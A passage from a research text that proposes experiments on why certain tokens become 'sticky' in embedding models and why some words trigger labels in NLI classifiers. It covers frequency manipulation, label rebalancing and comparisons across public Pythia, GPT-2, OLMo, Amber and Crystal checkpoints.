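The most direct test of frequency is to change how often a token occurs and train the model again. Researchers can make a token rarer by splitting some of its occurrences into smaller tokens, which leaves the text unchanged, whereas deleting sentences would also remove other words. They could choose hundreds of tokens at random, split 0%, 90%, 99% or 100% of each one's occurrences, and compare them all in a single training run.

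Counting sticky tokens would be almost useless because they are so rare. At the rate found in Sentence-T5-base, 200 random tokens would include 0.13 sticky ones on average. Researchers would instead need to measure how far each token moves the similarities, whether or not it passes the threshold. If making tokens 100 times less frequent doesn't change how far they move the similarities, the frequency account fails for this effect.

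For label association, researchers could take a neutral word from a dataset like SNLI and change the share of its occurrences labelled "contradicts", while keeping the word's total count and the overall balance of labels fixed. The simple model in which each word contributes independently then makes a numerical prediction. Take a pair to which the classifier gives a 90% probability of "follows" and 5% for each alternative. Adding the word should change the probability of "contradicts" as follows:

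| Share of the word's occurrences labelled "contradicts" | Predicted probability of "contradicts" |
|---|---|
| 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 90% | 49% |

A real network doesn't have to match these numbers, but its answers should change in the same order. If they don't, or if "tv" still triggers "contradicts" after researchers balance its labels, label association is not the main cause. A second word with the same count and unchanged labels would be the control.

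### Open models for a first test

Some of these questions do not require new pretraining. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs with different random seeds for each of five Pythia model sizes. Each run has 154 checkpoints, and the training data are public. The paper also describes MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models trained from different seeds. These are encoders, so they are closer to many of the embedding models with known sticky tokens.

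GPT-2 is more suitable than Pythia for studying the shifted table because Pythia has separate input and output tables. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes public reruns of GPT-2 small and medium with five seeds each, although one medium run has a known fault.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) lists larger models with public checkpoints, including OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also lists Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the same project. Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal on a mixture oriented towards code. Researchers can use such pairs to compare models trained on different texts, but the models may also differ in other ways.

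OLMo v1.7 and Pythia have nearly the same tokenizer, but by Land and Bartolo's counts, at least 164 tokens are under-trained only in OLMo. To test the under-training explanation, researchers could build embedding models from both with the same contrastive training and check whether those tokens change similarity scores more in the OLMo version.

Researchers could compare the Pythia models trained from different random seeds to see whether the same tokens become sticky every time. Suppose they turned ten of these models into embedding models and found 20 sticky tokens in each, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. If each run produced its sticky tokens at random, we would expect only about 0.0004 tokens to be sticky in three or more models. Even one such token would point to a cause that the runs share, such as the training text, the tokenizer or the training method. If the lists did not overlap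 at all, frequency could not be the main cause, because every run used the same text.
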